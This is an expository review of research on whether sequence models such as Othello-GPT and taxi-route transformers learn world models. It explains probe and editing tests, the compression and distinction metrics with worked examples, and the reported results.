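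In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a small decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth layer, these trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons associated with one pattern that makes a square legal, such as a diagonal line of discs. For squares away from the centre, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the square legal. In positions where a different pattern made it legal, this happened only 0.8% of the time. The neurons therefore contribute to the rules that the trees describe. But 7.7% is low, and Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms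 for predicting the same moves.

Many of the rules in the sixth layer use the state of the board to work out which moves are legal. A network that uses a world model has to do this somehow, and a hand-written program would also check one line at a time. The a4 rule is harder to reconcile with a compact procedure for updating the board, but it doesn't conflict with the definition either.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think that many networks may combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics, and they cite earlier findings on Othello-GPT by Nanda's and Hazineh's groups as an example. If a network fits the equations only approximately, they would say that it has a world model that partly explains its behaviour.

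Mitchell wants more than this from a world model. She compares the bag of heuristics to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets. It gives mostly accurate predictions, but it is hard to use for other questions and wouldn't adapt to a ten-by-ten board. (Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares, so nobody could test this without retraining it.)

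### World models and understanding

*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) argues that even a tidy world model would fall short of human-like understanding. Its definition of a world model is stronger than Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's because it includes rules for how states change. The paper borrows Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in the input stretch and tips over the first. Dominoes in another stretch fall only if the computer finds a divisor.

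A model that tracks every domino provides one explanation of why a domino in that stretch never fell, which is that its neighbours didn't fall either. It doesn't provide the better explanation, which is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi make similar points about mathematical proofs and Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. A reader can verify every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order, and can picture Bohr's electrons jumping between orbits without knowing that he introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

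An obvious reply is to add "the input is prime" to the list of states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that people could then defend the idea against any counterexample by adding more states, which would make it unfalsifiable. This answer is weaker against Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, because an added state would have to meet the same conditions as any other. An investigator could test whether a simple probe can read primality from the activations, whether a simple map can also compute it from the input, and whether editing its representation in the activations changes the output.

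Even if all that succeeded, it would show only that the network represents and uses primality, not that it understands primality as the reason for what the dominoes do. So Gupta and Pruthi's main point still holds. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would probably not object, since they think that asking whether a network "understands" its input is likely to cause misunderstandings.

### Whether editing tests are circular

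In a footnote to *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues object to using edits as evidence of a world model. An editing test requires an agent to adapt its behaviour when someone intervenes on its world model, which they think amounts to assuming that the agent performs well under interventions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Relying on edits would therefore mean assuming from the start that the agent has a world model.

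This objection doesn't seem right for the Othello experiments. The investigators measured whether the moves followed the edited board instead of assuming they would. The moves could have failed to follow it, and they did fail when Hazineh and colleagues edited the last two layers of their network. There is similar evidence against some chess probes. The theorem also concerns changes to the environment, whereas an edit changes the activations and leaves the game alone. If the theorem did apply, it would support inferring a causal model from observed adaptation.

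A related but more serious worry is that, because investigators use the probe to choose the edit, a powerful probe might find edits that produce the desired moves even in a network that doesn't represent the board. Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen with random networks. However, they fitted their map to make the edits succeed, while the Othello researchers fitted their probes to boards and looked at the moves only afterwards. Nanda and colleagues also used a single linear direction for each label, which makes it much less likely that an edit works by accident. Anyone repeating the test should keep both safeguards.

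### Internals and behaviour

A program can predict perfectly without containing anything most people would call a model. Beckmann and Queloz recall "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 hypothetical machine, which appears intelligent because it stores a massive table of inputs and outputs. For ten-move sequences on the three-position line, a table listing the legal next moves after every shorter prefix would make no mistakes.

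The basic definition doesn't by itself exclude such a table. Suppose each row has its own activation, which is 1 when the program uses that row and 0 otherwise. A linear map can then map every row to the correct position. But a probe fitted to some of the rows couldn't predict the positions for the others, and it would fit just as well if someone had assigned the prefixes to rows at random. Testing on new prefixes and comparing with a random control function both detect the table.

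A network may contain many facts that a probe can read but the network doesn't use. Even when a state is both readable and useful, the network may lack a good model of how it changes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, simulated a controller that swings up a pole on a moving cart. They gave it the exact state but added noise to its predictions of the next state. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the controller's performance fell. They also found trained agents that earned high rewards even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. Unlike Othello-GPT, these agents had a built-in component for predicting the next state, but the experiments show why a probe result is weak evidence about how well a network models changes in state.

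Vafa and colleagues judge a network by the sequences it allows, which is reasonable for checking whether its directions follow real streets. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg look inside a network partly to learn whether its good performance will continue beyond the cases tested.

Both approaches can test causal completeness, which means that the board determines the network's whole output. If it does, any two move lists that lead to the same board must produce the same predictions. If a network gives clearly different probabilities after two such lists, its output depends on something besides the board, and an investigator can discover this without examining activations.

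## Testing whether a model merges and separates states correctly

Vafa and colleagues use three scores to measure how well the suffixes a network allows after a prefix reflect the state that the prefix leads to. One score compares prefixes that lead to the same state, and the other two compare prefixes that lead to different states. All three are precisely defined, but computing them exactly would require running the network on an enormous number of suffixes, so published scores depend on how the investigator sampled prefixes and suffixes. They also depend on the acceptance threshold ε.

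### Recovering a DFA

Write L(q) for the set of legal suffixes from state q, and A(s) for the set of suffixes that the model allows after prefix s. A model allows a suffix if it gives each token a probability above ε when that token's turn comes. So a₁a₂…aₖ belongs to A(s) if

m(aⱼ | s a₁ … aⱼ₋₁) > ε for every j from 1 to k.

A model recovers the DFA if A(s) = L(q) for every legal prefix s, where q is the state that s leads to. It has to allow all the legal suffixes and none of the illegal ones, even after prefixes that weren't in its training data. It can divide its probability among the legal tokens in any way, as long as each gets more than ε.

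Exact next-token prediction is equivalent to the requirement above, although it looks weaker. It means that, for every legal prefix s and every token a, m(a | s) is above ε exactly when a is a legal next token.

One direction is immediate. If A(s) and L(q) are the same set, they contain the same one-token suffixes, and that is exact next-token prediction.

For the other direction, suppose the model satisfies exact next-token prediction. Take a legal prefix s and any suffix a₁a₂…aₖ. Since s is legal, the model allows a₁ if and only if a₁ is legal. If a₁ is illegal, the whole suffix is illegal, because nothing leads out of the reject state. The model doesn't allow the suffix either, because allowing a suffix means allowing every token in it. If a₁ is legal, then sa₁ is also a legal prefix, and the same argument applies to a₂. Continuing this way, we either reach an illegal token, so the suffix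 is in neither A(s) nor L(q), or reach the end, so it is in both. Therefore A(s) = L(q).

This argument needs the model's predictions to be exact after s, sa₁, sa₁a₂ and so on, and therefore after every legal prefix. The next-token test is much weaker, because it checks only the top prediction after the prefixes in a test set.

### Cumulative Connect-4

A model can be right about the next token almost every time without representing the state at all. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and n rows, and each disc falls to the lowest free space in its column. Play continues until the grid is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. A column is therefore a legal move until it holds n discs, and the state is the number of discs in each column.

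Suppose a model gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7, whatever the moves so far. With 1,000 rows there are 1,001⁷ states, and in 1,000⁷ of them (99.3%) no column is full, so every move is legal. In the other states, most columns are usually still open. If every state counts equally, 99.9% of the model's guesses are legal.

If the same model plays a complete game of 7,000 moves, the game is legal only if the model chooses each column exactly 1,000 times, which happens about once in 94 billion games. The model's errors are rare, but they all occur where the state affects which moves are legal, and a long game is almost certain to include at least one.

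### The interior and the boundary

Two boards with at least 100 free spaces in every column allow exactly the same suffixes of up to 100 moves. The Myhill–Nerode interior of two states is the set of suffixes that are legal from both:

I(q₁, q₂) = L(q₁) ∩ L(q₂).

By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two different states of a minimal DFA must disagree about some suffix. The Myhill–Nerode boundary B(q₁, q₂) collects the suffixes at which the disagreement begins. A suffix a₁…aₖ belongs to it if

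- a₁…aₖ is in L(q₁) but not in L(q₂), and
- a₁…aⱼ is in I(q₁, q₂) for every j from 1 to k − 1.

A boundary suffix is thus legal from both states up to its last token, which is legal only from q₁. Without that token, the suffix no longer separates the states. Boundary suffixes are minimal in this sense, but their lengths can vary widely. For one pair of Connect-4 boards in the paper, they range from 4 to 30 moves. The interior for the same pair contains about 8.8 × 10²⁷ suffixes of length 29, so someone testing random suffixes could easily miss the difference between the boards.

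The model's boundary, Bₘ(s₁, s₂), is defined the same way, but with A(s₁) and A(s₂) in place of L(q₁) and L(q₂), where s₁ and s₂ are prefixes that lead to q₁ and q₂. Vafa and colleagues use two fractions to compare the two boundaries. In these fractions, |X| is the size of the set X, and X \ Y is the set of everything in X that isn't in Y.

boundary recall = |B(q₁, q₂) ∩ (A(s₁) \ A(s₂))| / |B(q₁, q₂)|

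boundary precision = |Bₘ(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |Bₘ(s₁, s₂)|

Recall is the share of the true separating suffixes that also separate the two prefixes according to the model. Precision is the share of the model's separating suffixes that actually separate the states. A large interior does not make it easier to score well on either measure.

Distinction precision and distinction recall are the averages of the two respective fractions over sampled pairs of different states. For compression precision, both prefixes lead to the same state q, so the true boundary, L(q) \ L(q), is empty and the numerator is always zero. If the model's boundary contains any suffix, the pair scores 0. If the model's boundary is empty, as it should be, the fraction is 0/0, and Vafa and colleagues set the score to 1. Recall has no meaning here because the true boundary is empty.

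### A game with two columns

We can work all of this out by hand with two columns of height two. A state is the number of discs in each column. We compare (0,0), reached by the empty prefix, with (1,0), reached by the prefix "1".

From (1,0), column 1 has room for one more disc and column 2 has room for two. The interior has eight suffixes: 1, 2, 12, 21, 22, 122, 212 and 221. A suffix that is legal from (0,0) but not from (1,0) must contain two moves in column 1, and it becomes illegal from (1,0) at the second of these. Before that move, it contains one move in column 1 and at most two in column 2, so there are six boundary suffixes: 11, 121, 211, 1221, 2121 and 2211.

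A uniform guesser allows all six after both prefixes, so A(s₁) \ A(s₂) is empty and its recall is 0/6 = 0. (Its own boundary is empty as well, so its precision is 0/0. The convention that sets this to 1 shouldn't apply here, because the boundary ought not to be empty.)

Next, consider a model that rejects a column only if both of the last two moves were in that column. In other words, it never allows three in a row. It allows all six suffixes after the empty prefix, since none of them contains three in a row. After "1" it behaves like this:

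| Boundary suffix | Moves including the prefix "1" | Three in a row? | Does the model separate the prefixes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 111 | Yes | Yes |
| 121 | 1121 | No | No |
| 211 | 1211 | No | No |
| 1221 | 11221 | No | No |
| 2121 | 12121 | No | No |
| 2211 | 12211 | No | No |

The model's boundary contains only 11, because the model accepts a suffix after the empty prefix and rejects it after "1" only if the suffix begins with 11. Since 11 is one of the six suffixes that separate the two states, recall is 1/6 and precision is 1.

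The prefixes 12 and 21 both lead to (1,1), so they can be used to test compression. The model allows the suffix 22 after 21 (2122) but not after 12 (1222), so the pair scores 0 if 21 comes first. It also scores 0 in the other order, because the model allows 11 after 12 (1211) but not after 21 (2111).

Each column has only one space left at (1,1), so 22 is illegal. The model correctly rejects 22 after 12 but wrongly allows it after 21. Compression precision measures only whether the two answers match, so a model that wrongly allowed 22 after both prefixes would pass on that suffix. The uniform guesser, which allows everything after every prefix, gets a perfect compression score of 1. A high compression score is therefore weak evidence of a correct world model unless the distinction scores are high too.

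The order of the states also matters. Every suffix that is legal from (1,0) is also legal from (0,0), so the boundary from (1,0) to (0,0) is empty and its recall is undefined. A program that runs the test needs a rule for such pairs, such as swapping the two states.

### Running the test on a real network

In their street-map experiments, Vafa and colleagues define a state as the current intersection and the destination. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections, so there are about 21 million states. They estimate compression precision as follows.

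1. Pick a state at random, leaving out those from which a ride couldn't reach the destination within 100 moves.
2. Pick a length and walk backwards from the current intersection for that many steps, twice, choosing streets at random. Read forwards, the two walks are different prefixes of equal length that lead to the same state.
3. Sample M = 30 complete continuations from the model after the first prefix, using only tokens with a probability above ε = 0.01.
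4. Run each continuation after the second prefix. If the model gives any token a probability of 0.01 or less, the pair scores 0. Otherwise it scores 1.
5. Average over the pairs for each state, then over the states.

The distinction scores are averages over 1,000 pairs of different states, with one prefix chosen for each state. To estimate recall, all continuations of length k = 5 are searched for boundary suffixes of up to five tokens, and the model is run on these suffixes after both prefixes. To estimate precision, 30 continuations are sampled after the first prefix, and those the model doesn't allow after the second are kept. Each one is cut off at the first token the model rejects after the second prefix, then checked to see whether it really separates the states.

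Each of these choices affects the scores. Trying more continuations (a larger M) can only reveal more violations, so it lowers compression precision. For a network trained on the shortest routes between intersections, precision fell from 0.14 with 10 continuations to 0.12 with 20 and 0.10 with 30. Because nobody can try every continuation, the estimated precision tends to be too high.

The suffix length k has to suit the domain. Vafa and colleagues report that values above 5 made little difference on the street map, where a typical intersection allows only two directions and short suffixes separate most pairs of states. In cumulative Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, the shortest suffix that separates an empty board from a board with one disc has 1,000 moves, so a search up to length 5 would miss it. Length also affects the compression score. A network trained on random walks through Manhattan scored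 1.00 when they checked only one-token suffixes and 0.50 when they checked complete continuations.

Sampling states uniformly gives rarely visited parts of the map the same weight as busy ones. It also makes the distinction test fairly easy, since two random intersections are rarely neighbours and rarely have a large interior. Investigators who suspect that a network confuses similar states should deliberately sample similar states.

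The sampled continuations all start from the first prefix, so a pair can pass even if the model allows extra suffixes after the second. Running the check in both directions would catch this but take twice the computation. Vafa and colleagues mention that they use a prefix only if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above ε, but their detailed description of the sampling doesn't include this filter. The filter could matter a good deal, because it excludes from the test any prefix that the model effectively rules out.

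When a destination is distant, an investigator might mistake bad planning for an incoherent map. To complete a ride within 100 moves, a network has to avoid dead ends as well as keep track of its position. If the destination is 95 steps away, the network may produce an illegal turn because it planned badly. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, reused the compression score on the random-walk data but kept only pairs of intersections at most 50 steps apart, so scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

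The procedure changes for other domains. In Othello, Vafa and colleagues simulate 1,000 random games and find boards that occur in at least two. Random games diverge quickly, so these boards presumably come mostly from openings, and the score barely reflects late positions. For distinction, they choose two different boards after the same number of moves and estimate both boundaries by sampling 30 complete games. Their third domain is a puzzle in which three people sit in three seats and each statement, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", rules out some arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements still possible. They can't see the token probabilities of the language models they test on this puzzle, so they ask each model directly whether a further statement is valid. They try only five statements per pair, and they skip distinction precision because it would take too many queries.

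### Reading a compression score

A compression precision of 0.50 means that half the pairs passed, after averaging over states. It doesn't mean that half the continuations were wrong, because a single violating continuation is enough for a pair to score 0.

Suppose a share p of the continuations that a model generates after one prefix contain a token that it doesn't allow after the other. If p is the same for every pair, a pair passes with probability (1 − p)³⁰:

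| Violating continuations | Expected compression precision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.74 |
| 2.3% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.04 |

So a score of 0.50 could come from a model whose predictions are consistent on 97.7% of continuations. If each continuation has 50 tokens, this is about one violating token in 2,200. The same score could also come from a model that handles half the pairs perfectly and fails badly on the rest. Also reporting the share of violating continuations would distinguish these two models, and the investigator has already done the necessary computation.

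The strict rule follows from the definition, since one suffix can prove that a model doesn't treat two prefixes as the same state. But it makes comparisons across domains unreliable, because the score depends on how many suffixes are tested per pair. With five suffixes per pair, as in the seating puzzle, a model with 10% violations would score 0.59 instead of 0.04.

### Is the threshold arbitrary?

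Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call the acceptance threshold "ad hoc" and prefer a test that doesn't use one. A threshold can count a small difference in probability as a violation and miss a large one. When ε is 0.01, for example, a token with a probability of 0.012 after one prefix and 0.009 after another counts as a violation, but a token with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.02 doesn't.

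Vafa and colleagues anticipated the objection and repeated the street-map test with other thresholds. The table gives results for the networks trained on shortest routes and those trained on random walks, with standard errors of at most 0.06.

| ε | Shortest routes, compression | Random walks, compression | Random walks, distinction precision | Random walks, distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
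| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

As the threshold ε falls, the network allows more tokens, until it behaves like the uniform guesser. It then merges states whether or not they belong together. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every network has an incoherent world model at every threshold.

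That conclusion is convincing for the network trained on shortest routes, whose distinction recall never exceeded 0.29 at any threshold tested. For the network trained on random walks, it seems too strong. At ε = 0.0001, this network's distinction scores are nearly perfect, and its compression score of 0.79 could come from fewer than 1% of continuations. The paper also tests no thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.000001, where the best compromise may lie. The network does fall short of exact recovery at every threshold tested, but the figure of 0.50 depends heavily on the choice of 0.01 as the threshold.

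They also tried two other rules for deciding which tokens a model allows. Under the top-p rule, a model allows the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds p. As p increased from 0.9 to 0.999, the random-walk network's compression score rose from 0.16 to 0.73, while its distinction scores stayed at 0.94 or above. Under the top-k rule, a model allows its k most probable tokens. This rule suits street maps poorly, because at an intersection with two legal directions, k = 4 forces even a perfect model to allow two illegal tokens.

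However, the threshold alone can't cause a compression failure. If a model's probabilities depend only on the state, they are identical after both prefixes, and the pair passes whatever ε is. An ideal predictor of random walks would pass in this way, because its probabilities depend only on the current intersection, the destination and the number of steps so far, and the test uses prefixes of equal length. So when a network trained on random walks fails, its probabilities differ where they shouldn't, and the threshold only determines which differences count as failures.

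Even an ideal predictor can get a low compression score on some training data. Vafa and colleagues trained a third network on the quickest routes under 50 different sets of simulated traffic delays. The route so far gives hints about which set applies, so two prefixes that reach the same intersection can justify different predictions. Games between people may have a similar effect, because earlier moves reveal how strong the players are. In such cases, a low compression score shows that the network fails to recover the DFA, as defined, but not that it has lost track of the state.

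Distinction scores and recovery itself face a related problem. An ideal predictor of shortest routes gives no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it can't recover the street map at any threshold. Balogh and Jelasity make the same point about chess: training on strong players' games doesn't teach a network the difference between an illegal move and a bad one. Lowering ε helps only if the network still gives bad legal moves more probability than illegal ones. (There is also a simple arithmetical limit. Since the probabilities add up to one, no model can give 100 tokens more than 0.01 each, so ε must be smaller in a domain with that many legal moves.)

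Anyone who runs the test should therefore publish all three scores for a range of thresholds. If all three are high at any one threshold, the network is close to recovering the DFA for the sampled states, even if the scores at 0.01 are low.

A graded measure avoids the cut-off. Laufer and Kleinberg's *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models* compares how much probability a model gives to suffixes instead of sorting them into allowed and not allowed. To pass, the model must behave similarly, within a set tolerance, after prefixes that lead to the same state. After prefixes that lead to different states, its probabilities for suffixes that the DFA treats differently must differ by at least a set amount. Deciding whether a model passes still requires choosing both limits, but a small change in one token's probability no longer drops a pair's score from perfect to zero.

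*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studies transformers that write out intermediate steps, and compares the sets of neurons that are active after two prompts. If these sets are N₁ and N₂, compression is |N₁ ∩ N₂| / |N₁ ∪ N₂| for prompts that lead to the same state, and distinction is one minus this fraction for prompts that lead to different states. These scores need no threshold on token probabilities, but they don't measure which suffixes the network allows. A network could use different neurons after two prefixes that lead to the same state and still allow exactly the same suffixes after both. It would then have a low compression score here and a perfect one under the definition of Vafa and colleagues.

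## What the state tests found in street maps, Othello and logic puzzles

Vafa and colleagues tested networks on taxi directions, Othello and seating puzzles. In each domain they found networks that did well on older tests but badly on the new ones. They describe their taxi networks as "very far from recovering the true street map". But one of their Othello networks passed the new tests easily, and a later study found an accurate street map in the activations of one of the taxi networks.

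### Three kinds of taxi ride

The map of Manhattan in these experiments has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each with one of eight compass directions as its label. The city's taxi records for early 2014 show where each ride started and ended but not which way the driver went, so Vafa and colleagues had to construct the routes. They did this in three ways:

- Shortest paths connect the start and end of a real ride by the shortest route.
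- Noisy shortest paths do the same after randomly lengthening the streets to imitate traffic, with 50 different sets of delays.
- Random walks ignore the taxi records. They start at a random intersection and take between 3 and 100 random legal turns, and the "destination" is wherever the walk stops.

A training sequence consists of the origin, the destination, the turns and an end token. No origin-destination pair appears in both the training and test data. Vafa and colleagues trained a small and a large transformer on each set of routes and kept the one that predicted new routes better.

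| Training routes | Sequences | Tokens | Passes through the data | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | Until it overfitted | 12 layers, 89.3 million weights |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 5 | 48 layers, 1.5 billion weights |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1 | 48 layers, 1.5 billion weights |

All three networks produced valid routes between new pairs of intersections 96% to 99% of the time. A route was valid if every turn was legal and it reached its destination. For the network trained on shortest paths, 97% of the routes were also the shortest possible.

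### High scores on the old tests, low scores on the new

The older tests are the next-token test and a linear probe that reads the current intersection from the last layer. The compression and distinction scores use an acceptance threshold of 0.01.

| Network | Next-token test | Probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
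| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The older tests hardly distinguish the three networks, while the new scores show a wide gap between random walks and the other two.

Some of this gap arises because the test builds its prefixes from random walks through the streets, and a network trained on shortest paths was not trained to predict what follows such routes. Recovering the map requires correct predictions after these prefixes too, so the low scores are a fair measure of recovery. They are weaker evidence about how the network represents the kind of ride it was trained on.

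### Separating states but not merging them

The random-walk network has nearly perfect distinction scores, but half its pairs fail the compression test. The distinction test is much easier to pass. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found 104 different sets of legal turns among the intersections. The most common set covers only 9.6% of intersections, so two random intersections have different legal turns more than 90% of the time, and one turn is usually enough to tell them apart.

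The compression test looks just as easy with one-token suffixes. A typical intersection has two legal turns, and a network trained on random walks gives both a substantial probability. If the network identifies the right intersection after both prefixes, it allows the same turns, which explains the score of 100%. The full test samples 30 complete continuations for each pair of prefixes, many of them more than 80 turns long. A pair can therefore involve over 2,000 turns, and it fails if even one falls below the probability threshold after the second prefix.

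Beckmann and colleagues checked where these failures arise. They looked at 146 pairs, of which 94 failed, and could read the correct intersection from the activations at the end of both prefixes in every pair. So the network had merged the two prefixes correctly, at least as far as its position was concerned, and went wrong later in the ride. They then fixed 60 pairs of 12-move prefixes and changed only the destination:

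| Moves to the destination | Compression precision | Illegal turns per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 12–20 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| 31–45 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| 46–60 | 0.40 | 4.45 |
| 61–99 | 0.17 | 9.18 |

The network does well on pairs with a nearby destination but often fails on those with a distant one. About 28% of the continuations that Beckmann and colleagues sampled contained an illegal turn. If these were spread evenly over the pairs, almost no pair would have 30 continuations without an illegal turn.

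Distant destinations are rare in the model's training data because random walks tend to stay near where they began. A typical training ride starts 9 moves from its destination, compared with 32 for a random pair of intersections.

There may be a further cause in the network trained on shortest paths. Vafa and colleagues found that its compression score is lower at intersections with more two-way streets, but they don't explain the correlation.

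### Drawing the map

To show what the failures look like, Vafa and colleagues turned each network's routes into a map. They sampled 6,400 pairs of origin and destination, had the network generate a route for each, and ran an algorithm that starts with the real intersections and no streets. It follows each route turn by turn:

1. If the new map already has a street in the direction of the turn, follow it.
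2. If not, but the real map has one, add the real street.
3. If the real map has none either, invent a street to an intersection within half a mile. Choose the one from which the algorithm can follow the most remaining turns.
4. If the current intersection already has four outgoing streets, give up on the route.

The map for the random-walk network has invented streets all over Manhattan. Some pass over other streets, and one labelled northwest runs east.

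A few errors in the routes could perhaps produce such a messy map even if the network had the right one. As a control, Vafa and colleagues took valid routes and changed the label of a random turn in 20% of them, matching the share of the network's own routes that were invalid. The algorithm drew a much cleaner map from these altered routes.

The comparison shows that the network's errors aren't isolated random mislabellings, but not that the network contains the wrong map. A driver with a perfect map might be mistaken about where he is. He would then make a series of turns that would be legal if he were where he thinks he is. The algorithm would have to connect his real position to some place where the later turns fit, and would draw a flyover. The control contains no errors of this kind.

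The odd angles are also partly due to the algorithm, which ignores compass direction when it sets where an invented street ends. The algorithm also left out 1,987 of the 6,400 routes because it could not fit them. That is about 700 more than the number of invalid routes, so some valid routes probably failed because streets it had invented earlier were in the way.

### Detours

Vafa and colleagues next tested whether the networks could recover from a detour. As a network generated a route, they sometimes replaced its turn with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination within 100 moves. For random detours they picked any such turn at random, and for adversarial detours they picked the one with the lowest probability under the network. The table gives the share of valid routes, with standard errors of at most 0.05.

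| Training routes | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
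| Random walks | Adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

A test ride for the shortest-path network has about 39 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of rides include at least one. The 1% column shows that roughly a third of its routes also fail. A single detour therefore seems to be enough to make most routes fail, even though this network nearly always finds the shortest route when there are no detours.

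The random-walk network performs well until detours make up half or more of its turns. This matches the order of the networks' compression and distinction scores, which Vafa and colleagues take as support for those scores. Later results suggest a looser link between the scores and performance on detours. Teoh and colleagues trained four networks on the random walks with different objectives. One, trained to predict several future tokens at once, scored 0.32 on compression, against 0.65 for ordinary next-token training, but did slightly better when 75% of turns were random detours, at 87% against 85%.

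### Is there a map inside?

The networks may have scored low because they had no map, because their training routes had too little variety, or because the score penalizes small errors. The cause differs between the networks.

Beckmann and colleagues looked for the street map in the network's activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get one direction per intersection. In the random-walk network, these directions identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. The network also uses these directions. In 200 test cases, the researchers edited the taxi's encoded position so that a different turn would lead to the destination. The network chose the new turn 93% of the time after the edit and never chose it without the edit.

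The researchers also tested whether the network represents the streets, which requires modeling how moves change the state as well as representing the current state. They inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct next intersection's direction for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets. The network also appears to update its position as it goes instead of recomputing it from all the turns. When the researchers erased the position from the activations of earlier moves, the accuracy of reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%.

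So the random-walk network does have a map, and the network resembles the mistaken driver. The directions for more than 4,500 intersections overlap heavily, because most of their variation fits into 244 dimensions. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, signals for other intersections can be stronger and make an illegal turn likely. The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such positions make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the positions in rides between random pairs. They account for 57% of the random-pair rides that end in an illegal turn.

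To check this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move. Compression precision rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success under adversarial detours rose from 63% to 72%. This supports the explanation, but about two thirds of the shortfall in compression precision remained, so either the repair was incomplete or something else also contributes.

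The networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths seem to lack most of the map. Only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, respectively, passed the same decoding test. A linear probe trained to predict the next intersection was right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time, compared with 89.2% for random walks. A network's position can be readable while having little effect on its turns, which may reconcile these results with the probe scores of 0.91 and 0.92 that Vafa and colleagues reported. In the shortest-path network, a linear probe read the current intersection with 92% accuracy, yet edits along the probe's directions produced the intended turn only about a fifth of the time. Both networks represent the direction of the destination and use it to choose turns, which may help explain how they find good routes without a good map.

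The cause is probably the kind of route, because training only on the best routes doesn't show the network what happens on the others. The amount of training alone can't be the cause, because the network trained on noisy shortest paths is as large as the random-walk network and was trained on more tokens over its five passes (8.4 billion against 4.7 billion). Changing the training objective doesn't help much. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), the best of several new objectives raised compression on the shortest-path data only from 0.11 to 0.14, and distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29.

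The strictness of the score matters mostly for the random-walk network. Teoh and colleagues trained a narrower network on the same random walks for six passes instead of one. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original compression test on it, it scored 0.523, almost exactly the same as the larger network's 0.524. But it took an illegal turn on only 3.3% of rides between random pairs, compared with 8.5%, and it succeeded on 77.5% of adversarial detour rides, compared with 63.1%. The compression score missed a clear improvement. (The 0.65 that Teoh and colleagues report for this network comes from their easier version of the test, which leaves out distant destinations.)

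The score can also be too high. Beckmann and colleagues measured a compression precision of 0.40 early in the training of a similar network, when fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on real streets. The network scored this high because it gave both prefixes in a pair the same wrong continuations. The researchers recommend trusting a high compression score only if the network also navigates reasonably well.

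### Othello

Vafa and colleagues tested the two original Othello networks, one trained on synthetic games (random legal moves) and the other on championship games.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The stricter test confirms that the synthetic network has learned the rules of Othello. Its result agrees with those from the probes and the edits, although it uses only the network's outputs. The network's compression score of 0.98 is impressive because a single bad continuation out of 30 fails a pair. If the violations were spread evenly, fewer than one continuation in a thousand would contain one. The shared boards come mostly from openings, but each continuation runs to the end of the game.

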